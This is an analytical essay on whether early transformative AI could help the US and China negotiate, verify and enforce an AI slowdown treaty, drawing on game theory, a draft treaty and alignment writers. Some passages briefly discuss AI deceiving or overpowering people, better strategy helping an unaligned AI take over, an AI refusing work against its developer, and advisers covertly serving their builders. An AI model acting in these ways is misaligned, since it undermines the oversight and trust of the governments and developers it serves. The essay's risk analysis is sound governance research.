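# Using early advanced AI to help states and AI developers agree on governing AI

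## What is proposed, and the situation it is meant for

Some researchers who study how to govern AI safely propose that governments and AI companies use advanced AI systems to reach agreements about AI and to keep them. They care most about agreements that would slow dangerous AI development, through measures ranging from staggered releases to a full pause. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, lists automated negotiation, treaty verification and treaty enforcement among the AI applications worth building ahead of others, because rivals often fail to find a deal that would suit them all, or find one but cannot trust it.

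Suppose that the United States and China each have a company within a year or so of building an AI that could do most AI research. Each government would accept a limit on training if the other accepted the same one, but neither will reveal the strictest limit it would accept. Each gives its intelligence files to an AI model running on its own computers and has the model work out which terms would be better for that government than having no agreement. Both governments then give the results confidentially to another AI, which engineers from both countries have already examined. This AI proposes an eighteen-month cap on the computing power used in any single training run, with a date for review. After the governments sign, an AI inspector in each country's data centres reads operating logs that neither government would show to a foreign official. Every day it reports to the other government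 only whether any run exceeded the cap.

The scene is invented, but most of its parts are on Forethought's list, including confidential handling of each side's private information and an arms inspector that does not leak information.

The proposal would use early transformative AI. Transformative AI is usually defined as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution (Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). "Early" means the first such systems, before artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would vastly exceed human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The timing matters because the AI must be good enough to help negotiators and must arrive while there is still AI development left to limit.

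### Why rivals race when both would rather not

Katzke and Futerman describe the contest between the United States and China as a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. The payoffs below are Katzke and Futerman's, with the order in each cell reversed so that the United States' number comes first and China's second.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
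| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China restrains, the United States gets 10 by restraining and 2 by racing, so it should restrain. If China races, the United States gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing, so it should race. The same holds for China. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where both restrain and one where both race, and both countries prefer the first. Two governments that understand this can still end up in the bottom right corner, each racing because it expects the other to.

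If Washington believes China will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* to Washington and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is the better choice when *p* exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. This threshold is very low because the table gives a state that restrains alone a payoff of 0. If that payoff were −20, restraint would be better only when *p* is above roughly 72%. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes the general point that the payoffs largely set the minimum trust that cooperation requires, so one can work on the payoffs or on the trust.

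The prisoner's dilemma differs from the stag hunt in one cell of the payoff table. If racing against a restrained rival gave a side 12 instead of 2, each side would do best to race whatever the other did, and mutual trust would only make cheating more attractive. Anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but some solutions to a stag hunt, such as reassurance, do not help in a prisoner's dilemma. Which measures would work therefore depends on which game the AI race is.

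Katzke and Futerman's argument for the stag hunt depends on the racers' own premises, that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are informed and want above all to survive. From these they infer that racing invites a preventive attack by the rival, raises the chance of losing control of the system, and would give whoever runs it enormous power at home. A state that wants to survive should then prefer that nobody builds ASI. They also give an example in which a cautious state races anyway. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI if it builds one and a 20% chance that China will build one if it abstains, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. It builds ASI despite fearing it, because of what it believes China might do.

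Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not gone through peer review, let the payoffs vary and work out when each game arises. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − *W* (where *W* is the winner's advantage), and an uncontrolled ASI costs everybody *C*. A racing state that wins has a probability *s* of staying in control, which they set at 0.85, while a pausing state carries no such risk. A further quantity, σ, stands for uncertainty about the technology; when it is small, even a slight lead nearly guarantees victory. If *P* is a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, then the state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

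$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})(1-P) - 1$$

and prefers to pause even against a racing rival when

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)(1-P) - 1.$$

For two evenly matched states, with a winner who takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If both states think losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, they race, and a promise to stop would not hold. Above 8.9, both pause without an agreement. Between the thresholds they face a trust dilemma, in which a pause holds if each expects the other to keep it. Doubling σ moves this range to roughly 0.8 to 2.2, because neither side can be confident that a sprint would succeed. When one state is well ahead, the leader may pause out of caution and the laggard may use the pause to overtake, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

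The model has only one round and treats each country as a single mind, so its thresholds are not estimates of anything in Washington or Beijing. It is useful for showing that the AI race can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on beliefs about *C*. Near-parity, the case worked through above, is the hard one, and it isn't far from the real position. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

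Companies face similar choices. In the simulation games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), races developed between companies, between state-backed companies, and between states directly.

### Three ways for a deal to fail

The zone of possible agreement is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Suppose Washington, which is ahead, would accept a pause of up to eighteen months, and Beijing would sign only if the pause lasted at least twelve. Any length from twelve to eighteen months is then in the zone. If Washington's limit were nine months, the zone would be empty and no mediator could find a deal that both would accept.

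Two sides can fail to agree even when the zone of possible deals is wide, because each side's limit is private information that the other cannot check. Washington has a reason to claim that it could bear twelve months at most, and Beijing to claim that it needs at least twenty. If both stick to their bluffs, the talks collapse even though both wanted a deal. Intentions can be private too. In the signalling games of *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), one state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and may sincerely intend to respect its rival's sovereignty. The rival cannot verify this and may start a preventive war. To reassure it, the restrained state has to make a sacrifice that an unrestrained state would not make.

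In a commitment problem, both sides want a deal, but it fails because one or both will later have reason to break it. In the prisoner's dilemma that reason exists from the start, while in the stag hunt it appears only when a state suspects the other of cheating. This is why Katzke and Futerman separate verification from commitment. A commitment device changes the payoffs so that cheating is no longer worthwhile. Verification only makes cheating visible, which is enough if neither side wants to cheat first. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment device could change the payoffs when a state thinks its survival is at stake, so they rely on verification. If the situation is actually a prisoner's dilemma, verification won't be enough either, because a state could see its rival cheating and have no way to undo the breach.

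### The jobs an AI could do

"AI for agreements" covers at least six jobs:

- An analyst works for one party, estimating what that party would gain or lose under each possible deal and what the other side might accept.
- A drafter turns what the negotiators have settled into treaty text and looks for gaps and contradictions.
- A delegate negotiates or acts for one party, within limits that the party has set.
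- A mediator hears all the parties and proposes deals without belonging to any of them.
- An inspector checks compliance by reading confidential data and reports only its conclusions.
- An enforcer applies a penalty or restriction that the parties agreed beforehand, such as switching off chips after a breach.

These roles address different failures. An analyst can correct a government's mistaken view of its own interests, and a mediator can find terms acceptable to both sides that bluffing has hidden. The inspector addresses a problem that Katzke and Futerman take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who asked why arms control is so rare. Coe and Vaynman answered that monitoring has to reveal enough of a state's arsenal to prove compliance without revealing so much that the state becomes less secure, and often no level of access does both. An inspector that reads everything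 but discloses only whether the state is complying might avoid this tradeoff, provided both sides believe that it works this way.

The roles also differ in how much damage a bad AI system could do. An official can check an AI analyst's memo before acting on it, but an AI enforcer takes the action itself. Forethought suggests that sufficiently robust AI systems might enforce certain treaty provisions, but warns in the same paper that commitment tools could be dangerous. They could start a race to extort opponents with credible threats, or lock in choices that people made before they were wise enough to make them.

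### What an agreement would have to contain

A slowdown in AI development would require many detailed rules and procedures. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a complete treaty text with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is a nonprofit that considers artificial superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The group presents the numbers in the treaty as best guesses.

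The draft by Scher and colleagues first limits training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps of a training run. It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and lets anyone train freely below 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, one of the stronger models of mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the ceiling. Further training of existing models is capped at 10²³. Compute limits alone would not be enough, because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or more efficient to train. Scher and colleagues say they dislike this ban but think it necessary.

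Monitoring depends on tracking chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a declared facility within 120 days. The limit is set there because 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the monitored threshold and two years to reach the banned one. Inside the facilities, the parties can use inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared workloads. Outside them, the draft relies on intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers, whistleblower protections and up to twenty challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours.

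An AI inspector would clearly be useful here. For each monitored run, a new technical body gets supervised access to all the training code and data. Another article requires that body to give the US and Chinese governments everything it receives, unfiltered, although inspectors may not take data out of a training facility. Each country's leading company and defence ministry would probably be uncomfortable with this.

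Enforcement begins with a complaint, which the accused state must answer within five days, and moves on to tighter monitoring, loss of hardware and sanctions. As a last resort, any party may take "protective actions" against a state or group that is building ASI, up to cyberattacks and air strikes on data centres, and the others promise not to treat these as aggression. Challenge inspections and findings of violation go through an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and whose first members are the United States and China. This is a weakness, because as drafted either of the two countries that matter most could block an inspection on its own soil, leaving the other with only its own intelligence and the threat of force.

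The treaty has no end date, and its exit terms are severe. A state may leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice and spend that time handing over or disabling its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. A state that regrets signing would therefore end up without the treaty or the chips. Finke recommends four months' notice instead. He imagines a state outside the treaty that has acquired enough chips to match the signatories and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory with that much notice could still stay ahead. A shorter notice period makes joining less frightening, but it also makes breaking out easier.

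Finke also looked at how earlier treaties end, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. None of those he surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once its purpose is complete. Their clauses on ending mostly cover states that want to leave early. Because a permanent halt to AI development would forgo large benefits, he proposes a halt for a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development that will apply afterwards.

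A negotiator for a slowdown has to settle dozens of numbers and procedures, many of them linked, and the right numbers change every year. That is some reason to think that cheap, fast and competent analysis would help. It is also possible to prepare ahead of time. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a future in which the US government runs the development of human-level AI. It proposes that the project include a division to plan for diplomacy with adversaries and a team to build verification technology, so that a deal remains possible if racing turns out to be unsafe.

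### Whether thinking is what is missing

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty has no political backing and that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about ASI to agree to a halt. They expect this to change once leaders understand the risk. If so, AI systems that forecast well and explain clearly might help them understand it. Roussel and colleagues believe that perceptions are already shifting, though their evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and government initiatives from 2023 and 2024. One of their examples, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, was revoked in January 2025.

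The opposing view is that governments understand the situation well enough and race because racing serves them. In the model above, this means they estimate that *C* is below the lower threshold. Better analysis might raise or lower that estimate. If the estimate stays below the threshold, the zone of possible agreement stays empty, and there is no deal for a mediator to broker or an inspector to verify.

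The evidence therefore has to show that better thinking would produce agreements that would otherwise fail. It is not enough to show that AI can write a sound treaty or win a negotiation exercise. This requires cases in which the parties missed an acceptable deal that was within reach, and in which more analysis, a better proposal or a more trusted check would have led them to sign and then comply.

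## The strategic arguments for giving early AI this job

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI were debating what the first very capable systems would have to do well before anyone sketched an AI mediator. Even if one developer builds its AI safely, a careless competitor could still build a dangerous one a year later. One way to deal with that competitor is to use early AI to help rivals agree on a slowdown. Advocates of this approach make their case mostly in essays and forum posts, which can show that each step could plausibly lead to the next but not that Washington or Beijing would take this route.

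### One decisive act or many modest ones

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gave the most demanding answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later published the draft treaty described above. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so about two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too.
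2. If all the powerful developers hold back, they only postpone that date, unless progress in both hardware and software stops across the whole world.
3. An AI too weak to be dangerous will not stop the other developers.
4. The first developer must therefore use a powerful AI for a "pivotal act", one very large action that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous system.

His usual example is an AI that burns every GPU, the type of chip that trains most AI models. He does not recommend this and uses it only to indicate how much power the task takes. He also denies that any weak pivotal act exists, arguing that if a harmless system were enough to stop every other project, people could probably do the job now without it. He dismisses the idea of using a chatbot to improve public debate because better debate would not stop the next developer six months later.

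Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a reply the same year, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano 2022), that no single act has to be pivotal. He thinks aligned AI systems could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up the "free energy", the unexploited opportunities that an unaligned AI could otherwise use to grow explosively. He also argues that a company with enough hard power to shut down the world's chips could dictate anything else it liked, and that governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He grants that getting restrictions through ordinary policy would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

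Christiano, though, agrees with Yudkowsky that a ban on powerful AI needs a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was smaller. In 2019 he thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to a novel challenge of this size, and the response to COVID lowered his estimate.

An AI-assisted treaty fits neither picture neatly. It would be pivotal in Yudkowsky's sense if it stopped dangerous projects everywhere, but the AI would not have to overpower anyone, because states would supply the inspectors, the sanctions and, if necessary, the air strikes. This seems to get around his third premise. But states already have inspectors and air forces, so advocates have to name something that states lack and a fairly modest AI could supply. This might be terms that neither side would have found, or an inspector that neither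 side fears. If states lack nothing of this sort, Yudkowsky is right that a weak AI adds little.

### Spending AI labour on restraint

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes a version of the argument that is closer to Christiano's. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he distinguishes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems do more and more of the work of building stronger AI systems, so the frontier moves faster and faster. In the safety loop, the same increasingly capable systems help with alignment research, judging risk, and coordination and governance. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith says he wants to push the safety loop hard because humans, who are slow and scarce, will probably run out of time if they do the safety work while AI does the capabilities work. He calls the general project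 "AI for AI safety".

The argument for restraint adds that even automated alignment research takes time, which slowing AI development would provide, so some AI labour should go into making a slowdown possible. Carlsmith himself doubts this step in a 2026 essay on what he calls capability restraint. He calls restraint "an especially political problem" that depends on what people and institutions want, so large amounts of AI labour may do less for it than for technical research. He names political will as the first and most central bottleneck. He still expects AI labour to change which kinds of restraint are feasible, but does not say by how much.

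Part of his case is that the incentives may be better than they look. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence alone and 60% if its rival does. If both hold back, the risk falls to 10% and the world order is somewhere between the two countries' preferences. If a government values extinction at 0, an order led by its own country at 1, an order led by the rival at *v*, and the shared order halfway between the last two, then when the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. Holding back is better when *v* is above about 0.11. On these numbers, a government would hold back if its rival did, unless it thought living under the rival's order was nearly as bad as extinction.

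This assumes that the government believes the extinction figures. Carlsmith points out that a government which sees no risk of losing control of AI will rush no matter what its rival does, and will not want a deal for everybody to slow down. With such a government, the AI labour that matters might be demonstrating the risk, as Christiano suggests.

Where the will does exist, AI looks well suited to a problem in Carlsmith's essay. A lasting slowdown needs a way to decide when development may continue. Within one country, a company can submit a safety case (a documented argument that its next system is safe) to a regulator that keeps the company's secrets. This doesn't work between rival countries, because an international body would need the American project's most sensitive methods to judge its safety case. Some of the body's staff might be working for China, and Washington would assume that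 everything leaked immediately to any secret Chinese project. Carlsmith mentions AI-assisted evaluation as one possible solution but does not develop it. The obvious candidate is an AI inspector that reads the safety case and reports only a verdict. This would be much harder than checking whether a training run exceeded a cap, because the inspector would have to judge a system that nobody has built yet.

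AI labour would probably help less with a weakness of any limit on chips, which is that algorithms keep improving. Carlsmith cites a rate at which the compute needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with 10% of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% would catch up in about four and a half. A pause would itself slow this progress, but automated research could speed it up. Policing algorithm research directly would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. He concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of a pause lasting a few years but should not count on decades.

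He thinks a delay of a few years would be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both, a delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. His main worries about restraint in practice, which this calculation leaves out, are that enforcing it could concentrate power dangerously and that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states. AI labour could make both problems worse, for example if one country used AI-powered military dominance to impose the slowdown on everybody else.

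### Tools that find and check deals

Forethought recommends automated negotiation and verification partly because talks often run short of time, involve many parties and rarely let them share information openly. An AI could search a very large range of possible agreements and estimate how each potential coalition would view them. Forethought adds that getting these tools even slightly before the dangerous capabilities they help to manage could matter.

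The argument assumes that limited bandwidth and secrecy are what block a deal between AI rivals. This is very plausible for some negotiations. It's less clear for a slowdown, since two governments that both wanted one could probably draft a rough version in an afternoon, but would then struggle to trust each other to comply. A slowdown would therefore depend mostly on verification, which is also the tool furthest from being ready.

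Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) lists six technologies roughly in order of how achievable they are with present AI. Software that interviews the members of a group and proposes a consensus comes first. Automated negotiation comes second, but Forethought warns that the security needed for high-stakes talks is not possible today. Confidential monitoring and verification comes last, because the very useful versions may need extremely high reliability. Near-term AI could therefore help a company board reach a decision well before it helps two nuclear powers inspect each other. Forethought sensibly recommends learning from low-stakes uses first, though success in one of its suggested pilots, an office thermostat, would be weak evidence that AI can help with treaties.

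Forethought also says that the benefits of better coordination may be "close to necessary" for a safe transition to more powerful AI, because competition pushes developers to race. This supports the need for coordination, but it doesn't show that the coordination has to come from new AI tools. Forethought lists collusion between AI companies and coup plots among the possible harms of these tools. A confidential mediator that lets AI companies negotiate a slowdown, for example, would also let them collude on prices.

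### A society competent enough to stop itself

Douglas (2025) argues in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people end it, the cause will be poor collective action, institutions and reasoning. Above some threshold of competence in these areas, humanity could largely eliminate the risk of destroying itself, perhaps permanently. Douglas expects AI to bring unprecedented gains in this competence as it becomes more dangerous. Douglas concludes that raising it should be a core strategy, possibly with a higher priority than technical alignment, because a society above the threshold could put off the alignment problem for as long as it needed to.

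The premise that nobody wants the world to end is true, but people can still accept a risk that it will. Douglas's own example is that some people would accept a substantial risk of misaligned AI if it brought medical advances soon enough to save their families. A government could accept the same risk for military reasons, and better reasoning would only make it more certain of its choice.

One commenter also objected to the threshold, arguing that improving a society's reasoning and coordination is an endless task, so no level of competence would make it permanently safe. Douglas agreed, and said that the feasible goal is a tipping point beyond which a society can keep solving new problems. This is more plausible, but it gives up much of the original promise, because a society that has to keep solving problems will eventually have to solve alignment too. A slowdown agreement needs less than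 either version, because it only requires a few governments to be competent about one technology for a few years.

Another commenter asked why the tools wouldn't produce a few factions, each peaceful and well coordinated internally but hostile to the others. This is a serious objection in the case of the United States and China. AI that helps American agencies agree among themselves will probably arrive before an AI mediator between the two countries, because it doesn't need China's consent, while a mediator needs both governments to trust it. Internal coordination tools could make each country a more effective competitor before anything helps them cooperate.

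One reader thought that somebody in 1980 would have expected far more help with coordination from the internet than from today's language models, yet in practice the internet made things both better and worse. Douglas expects current models to have the same mixed effect by default. He sees some reason for more hope because a few companies control the leading models, and the heads of those companies worry more about extinction than the heads of social media companies worry about the harm they do. He also thinks it is easier to help a few powerful decision makers than to improve a whole society's debate, which suits diplomacy.

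### Advisers that recommend a pause

Wei Dai (2026), in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, proposes making AI systems better at strategy. They might then realise that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, is too dangerous while they are still poor at alignment, philosophy or strategy. If so, they could persuade people to pause and help them arrange it. Wei Dai had earlier hoped to make AI systems better philosophers that would guide humanity through the whole AI transition, but he now suspects this is too hard. Like philosophy, strategy gets little feedback from reality, but its goal is clearer, and developers can build on the small-scale strategic skills they already know how to train.

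He would rather have an AI advise people than refuse to do capabilities research. An AI that refused would be defying its developer, which could train the refusal away. An adviser that argues for a pause and leaves the decision to people gives the company less reason to intervene, though still some. One commenter worried that companies might train their models until the models became biased against accurate estimates of the risk from scaling up.

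The plan works only if near-human AI systems are already aligned, since better strategy would otherwise help them take over, as Wei Dai himself says. A commenter pointed out that plenty of people already understand that building superintelligence now is a bad idea, but they can't coordinate the world. Governments haven't listened to them, and an aligned AI that reached the same conclusion would be in the same position. The same commenter expects AI systems to have more influence eventually, but mostly in futures where they have taken it by force.

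An AI could offer both sides the same advice, which a human expert can't. An American strategist who urged Beijing to pause would have little success. Goldhaber builds his argument on this possibility in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*. He supposes that people have AI advisers they trust, that the advisers deserve this trust because they use reliable methods for finding out what is true, and that the advisers share those methods, so people can rely on the reasoning of one another's advisers. On these assumptions, if an uncontrolled intelligence explosion is dangerous, the advisers will tell everybody so, and humanity could coordinate on the answer.

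Goldhaber describes two ways this might happen. In the first, most of the world's public reaches the same conclusion and knows that everyone else has too, which sets off a cascade of open support for stopping. In the second, every government's adviser explains the strategic situation and the likely results of each move, which reduces the danger that somebody causes a catastrophe by mistake.

Knowing the payoffs is not enough for governments to coordinate in a stag hunt, because each must also have a reason to expect restraint from the other. A recommendation of restraint could provide that reason if each government knew that the other had received it and took it seriously. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, an honest adviser would have to tell each government that it would do better by racing. Advice can correct a government's mistakes about the payoffs but cannot change them, so Goldhaber's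 claim that shared strategic advice turns an adversarial game into a cooperative one is too strong. His suggestion that the advisers also recommend hardware and institutions for verification is more promising, because those would make a secret breach harder.

He insists that nobody should build the advisers to promote a particular policy, since people would stop trusting them. This is hard to reconcile with Wei Dai's plan, whose purpose is to bring about a pause. A Chinese official who learned that an adviser's American builders had hoped for a pause while American companies were ahead would have good reason to ignore the adviser.

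Sharing methods also has a drawback. A commenter on *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches*, a forum version of Forethought's 2026 piece, noted that tools built on the same class of models would fail in the same ways. If Washington and Beijing consult two copies of one model and get the same answer, they learn little more than they would from one copy. Agreement between models that rival countries built separately would be better evidence, but those models are less likely to share the methods that Goldhaber's argument needs.

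### The timing problem

One of Goldhaber's own reasons for doubt is that building trustworthy advisers may take longer than building smarter ones. This worry applies to every version of the proposal. Good diplomats can plan, persuade and predict what other people will do, and the same skills would help an AI deceive or overpower people. AI may therefore become useful for high-level diplomacy only shortly before it becomes dangerous. If AI systems take over AI research in the meantime, that interval will be even shorter.

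Carlsmith argues that an AI capable of escaping human control would also be capable of alignment research at the level of the best human experts, so for some period before a catastrophe, somebody would probably have AI systems that could do that research. Similar reasoning applies to diplomacy, because an AI that could outmanoeuvre governments could presumably also advise them. Neither argument establishes how long that period would last.

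States need this period to last many months. If it lasts a year, the 120 days that the draft treaty allows for moving chip clusters would use up a third of it. In the remaining eight months, engineers from both countries would have to examine the AI mediator, and the governments would have to negotiate, sign and ratify the treaty. Governments might also start late. Christiano doubts that a strong consensus about the danger will form before AI systems pose a meaningful annual risk of catastrophe.

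Douglas, replying to a commenter who raised the problem, suspects that people could already get much more out of existing models than they do. He thought that Claude 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, might be good enough for any use that requires everybody to have their own AI. He says the uses that might need more advanced systems, such as international coordination and oversight of AI companies, need only a few users. He accepts that the approach fails if AI progress becomes really fast. He is right that having few users helps, but those users could still be slow to adopt AI. Foreign ministries and intelligence agencies handle secrets and have good reason to distrust foreign software, and Douglas lists international coordination among the areas where adoption could be very difficult.

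Another commenter expected AI to clearly benefit coordination only once it beats the best human experts at negotiation and politics, and added that it might be hard to show that such a system was not subtly helping its developer. Douglas replied that weaker versions could be tested early, so that the form of the tool is familiar and only the model inside it has to change. That should shorten the delay but not remove it, since suspicious engineers on both sides would have to examine each new model.

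Christiano also expects AI to help with research in small ways well before it can double the pace of AI research, rather than switching suddenly from useless to dangerous. The same may be true of treaty drafting and analyzing proposals. If so, governments could get some benefit years before the dangerous period, though from the kind of help they need least urgently.

The best reply is probably to make the first agreement less demanding. Carlsmith prefers a series of conditions that developers must meet at each new level of capability to one long pause. He puts particular value on "building the brakes", or making sure that governments could stop if the evidence of danger grew stronger. Rivals could agree on monitoring and on what would trigger a halt before anyone has to halt. Each side would give up less under such a deal, so weaker AI tools, or none, might be enough to reach it. Carlsmith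 notes that the parties could then use any time gained through restraint to strengthen the regime. Governments would still have to let a rival's inspectors or software into their data centres at a time when, if Christiano is right, many of their advisers will be telling them that the danger isn't real.

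## Which obstacles to agreement better thinking can remove, according to bargaining theory

Two governments that race to build ASI will end up dividing power between them somehow. They could avoid the danger by agreeing on roughly the same division in advance. Political scientists have long asked why states fight wars instead of making such agreements, and James Fearon gave the classic answer in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can go to war at a cost of $20 to each, with a 50% chance of winning the whole sum, so war is worth $30 to each of them. Both would prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. To explain a war, one therefore has to show why the states missed or refused such a split, not just that each hoped to gain from fighting.

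The same example describes a race if the $20 stands for the chance of losing control of the technology. But war is always destructive, while AI development also brings medicines and economic growth. A government that sees racing as a $10 bonus instead of a $20 cost will want at least $60, so two such governments cannot agree on how to divide $100. The zone of possible agreement stays empty unless the governments come to see racing as more dangerous.

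Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might fail to settle even when both expect to lose something by racing. They may have private information that they have reasons to misstate, or they may face commitment problems. He finds a third explanation, that the stakes cannot be divided, less convincing.

### Mistakes and secrets

If each state in the example is certain that it would win, each demands at least $80, and no split satisfies both. Fearon argues that two fully rational governments with the same information would make the same estimate of who would win. When two governments' estimates conflict, at least one of them has information the other lacks or has analysed the evidence badly.

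Fearon suspects that bad analysis may be the more important cause. If secret military strength often mattered, a leader facing a stubborn opponent would sometimes conclude that the opponent must be stronger than expected. He knew of no clear case of this in an international crisis, although leaders often revised their view of how willing an opponent was to fight. This is a remark in his conclusion, not the result of a systematic search, but it favours the proposal for AI analysts. Washington and Beijing can both count chips and test each other's released models. If they draw different conclusions about who would win a race, a good analyst on each side could bring their estimates closer together without revealing secrets.

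Disagreements caused by secrets are harder to remove. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. It couldn't use this knowledge to win concessions, because Russia would not have believed its claims without evidence, and explaining the war plan would have made it useless. An AI inspector could in theory have read the plan and told Russia only the odds, but Russia would then have had to trust the inspector's military judgement as well as its discretion. A company with a secret algorithmic advance would face the same difficulty.

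A government can also hide how much a race would cost it. Suppose Washington and Beijing are dividing the $100, each has an even chance of winning a race, and racing would cost Washington $20. Beijing's cost is somewhere between $0 and $40, with every amount equally likely, and only Beijing knows it. If Washington makes one final demand for $50, Beijing always accepts. If Washington demands $60, Beijing gets $40 by accepting, so it races if its cost is below $10, which happens a quarter of the time. Washington's average return is then $52.50, and no other demand does better. Even with an excellent AI analyst, a perfectly rational Washington would therefore demand $60 and accept a 25% chance of a race that both sides would like to avoid.

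Beijing could tell Washington how much it would lose, but if it would lose $30, it has an incentive to claim that it would lose only $5. Fearon proves that in a game of this kind, announcements that cost nothing to make do not change the demand or the risk, as long as the side making the demand doesn't choose at random. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Costly signals, such as mobilising troops, are more believable, but they can make war more likely.

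### A limit on every negotiating procedure

There is a limit to how well any procedure can draw out these secrets. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers one buyer and one seller who each know only their own value for an object. It shows that in general no procedure can make every worthwhile trade happen if both sides join voluntarily, both do best by reporting their values honestly, and no outsider pays a subsidy.

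The standard example, which appears in the textbook section *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, has both values spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a slowdown, the seller could be Washington, which would lose *c* by pausing for six months, and the buyer Beijing, which would gain *v* from the pause and would pay with some concession. If they made a deal whenever *v* exceeded *c*, the average gain, counting cases with no deal as 0, would be

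$$\int_0^1\!\int_0^v (v-c)\,dc\,dv = \frac{1}{6}.$$

To see why they can't get all of this, suppose that they do. A buyer with value *v* gets a deal with probability *v*, because that is the chance that the seller's cost is lower. A buyer who values the pause slightly more could pretend to value it slightly less and keep the difference whenever a deal went through. To remove this incentive to lie, the buyer's expected profit must rise with *v* at a rate equal to the chance of a deal. That profit is therefore at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 across the buyer's possible values. By the same reasoning, the seller's expected profit also averages at least 1/6. Their combined profits must therefore average at least 1/3, but their deals create an average gain of only 1/6.

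The best they can do is to give up the least valuable deals. If they agree only when *v* exceeds *c* by at least *k*, the profit that keeps both honest averages (1 − *k*)³/3, and the gains from their deals average 1/6 − *k*²/2 + *k*³/3. These are equal when

$$(1-k)^2(1-4k)=0,$$

so the smallest workable gap is *k* = 1/4. Both quantities are then 9/64, which is about 84% of the available 1/6.

A simple procedure achieves this. The buyer and the seller each put a price in a sealed envelope, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side gains by changing alone), a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.80 then offers about 0.62 and a seller with a cost of 0.65 asks for about 0.68, so they miss a deal that would have benefited both. An AI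 mediator that relied on the two sides' reports could not do better than this procedure in this example, however intelligent it was.

About 44% of the worthwhile deals fail, but only 16% of the value is lost, because the deals that fail are the ones with the least to gain. If both governments would gain a lot from a slowdown, secrecy about their exact limits probably won't prevent a deal. The theorem also doesn't apply when everybody already knows that a deal is worthwhile. If the pause were certainly worth more than 1 to Beijing and certainly cost Washington less than 1, both would always accept a price of 1. Evidence that convinced both governments of a large shared danger would therefore make bargaining easier.

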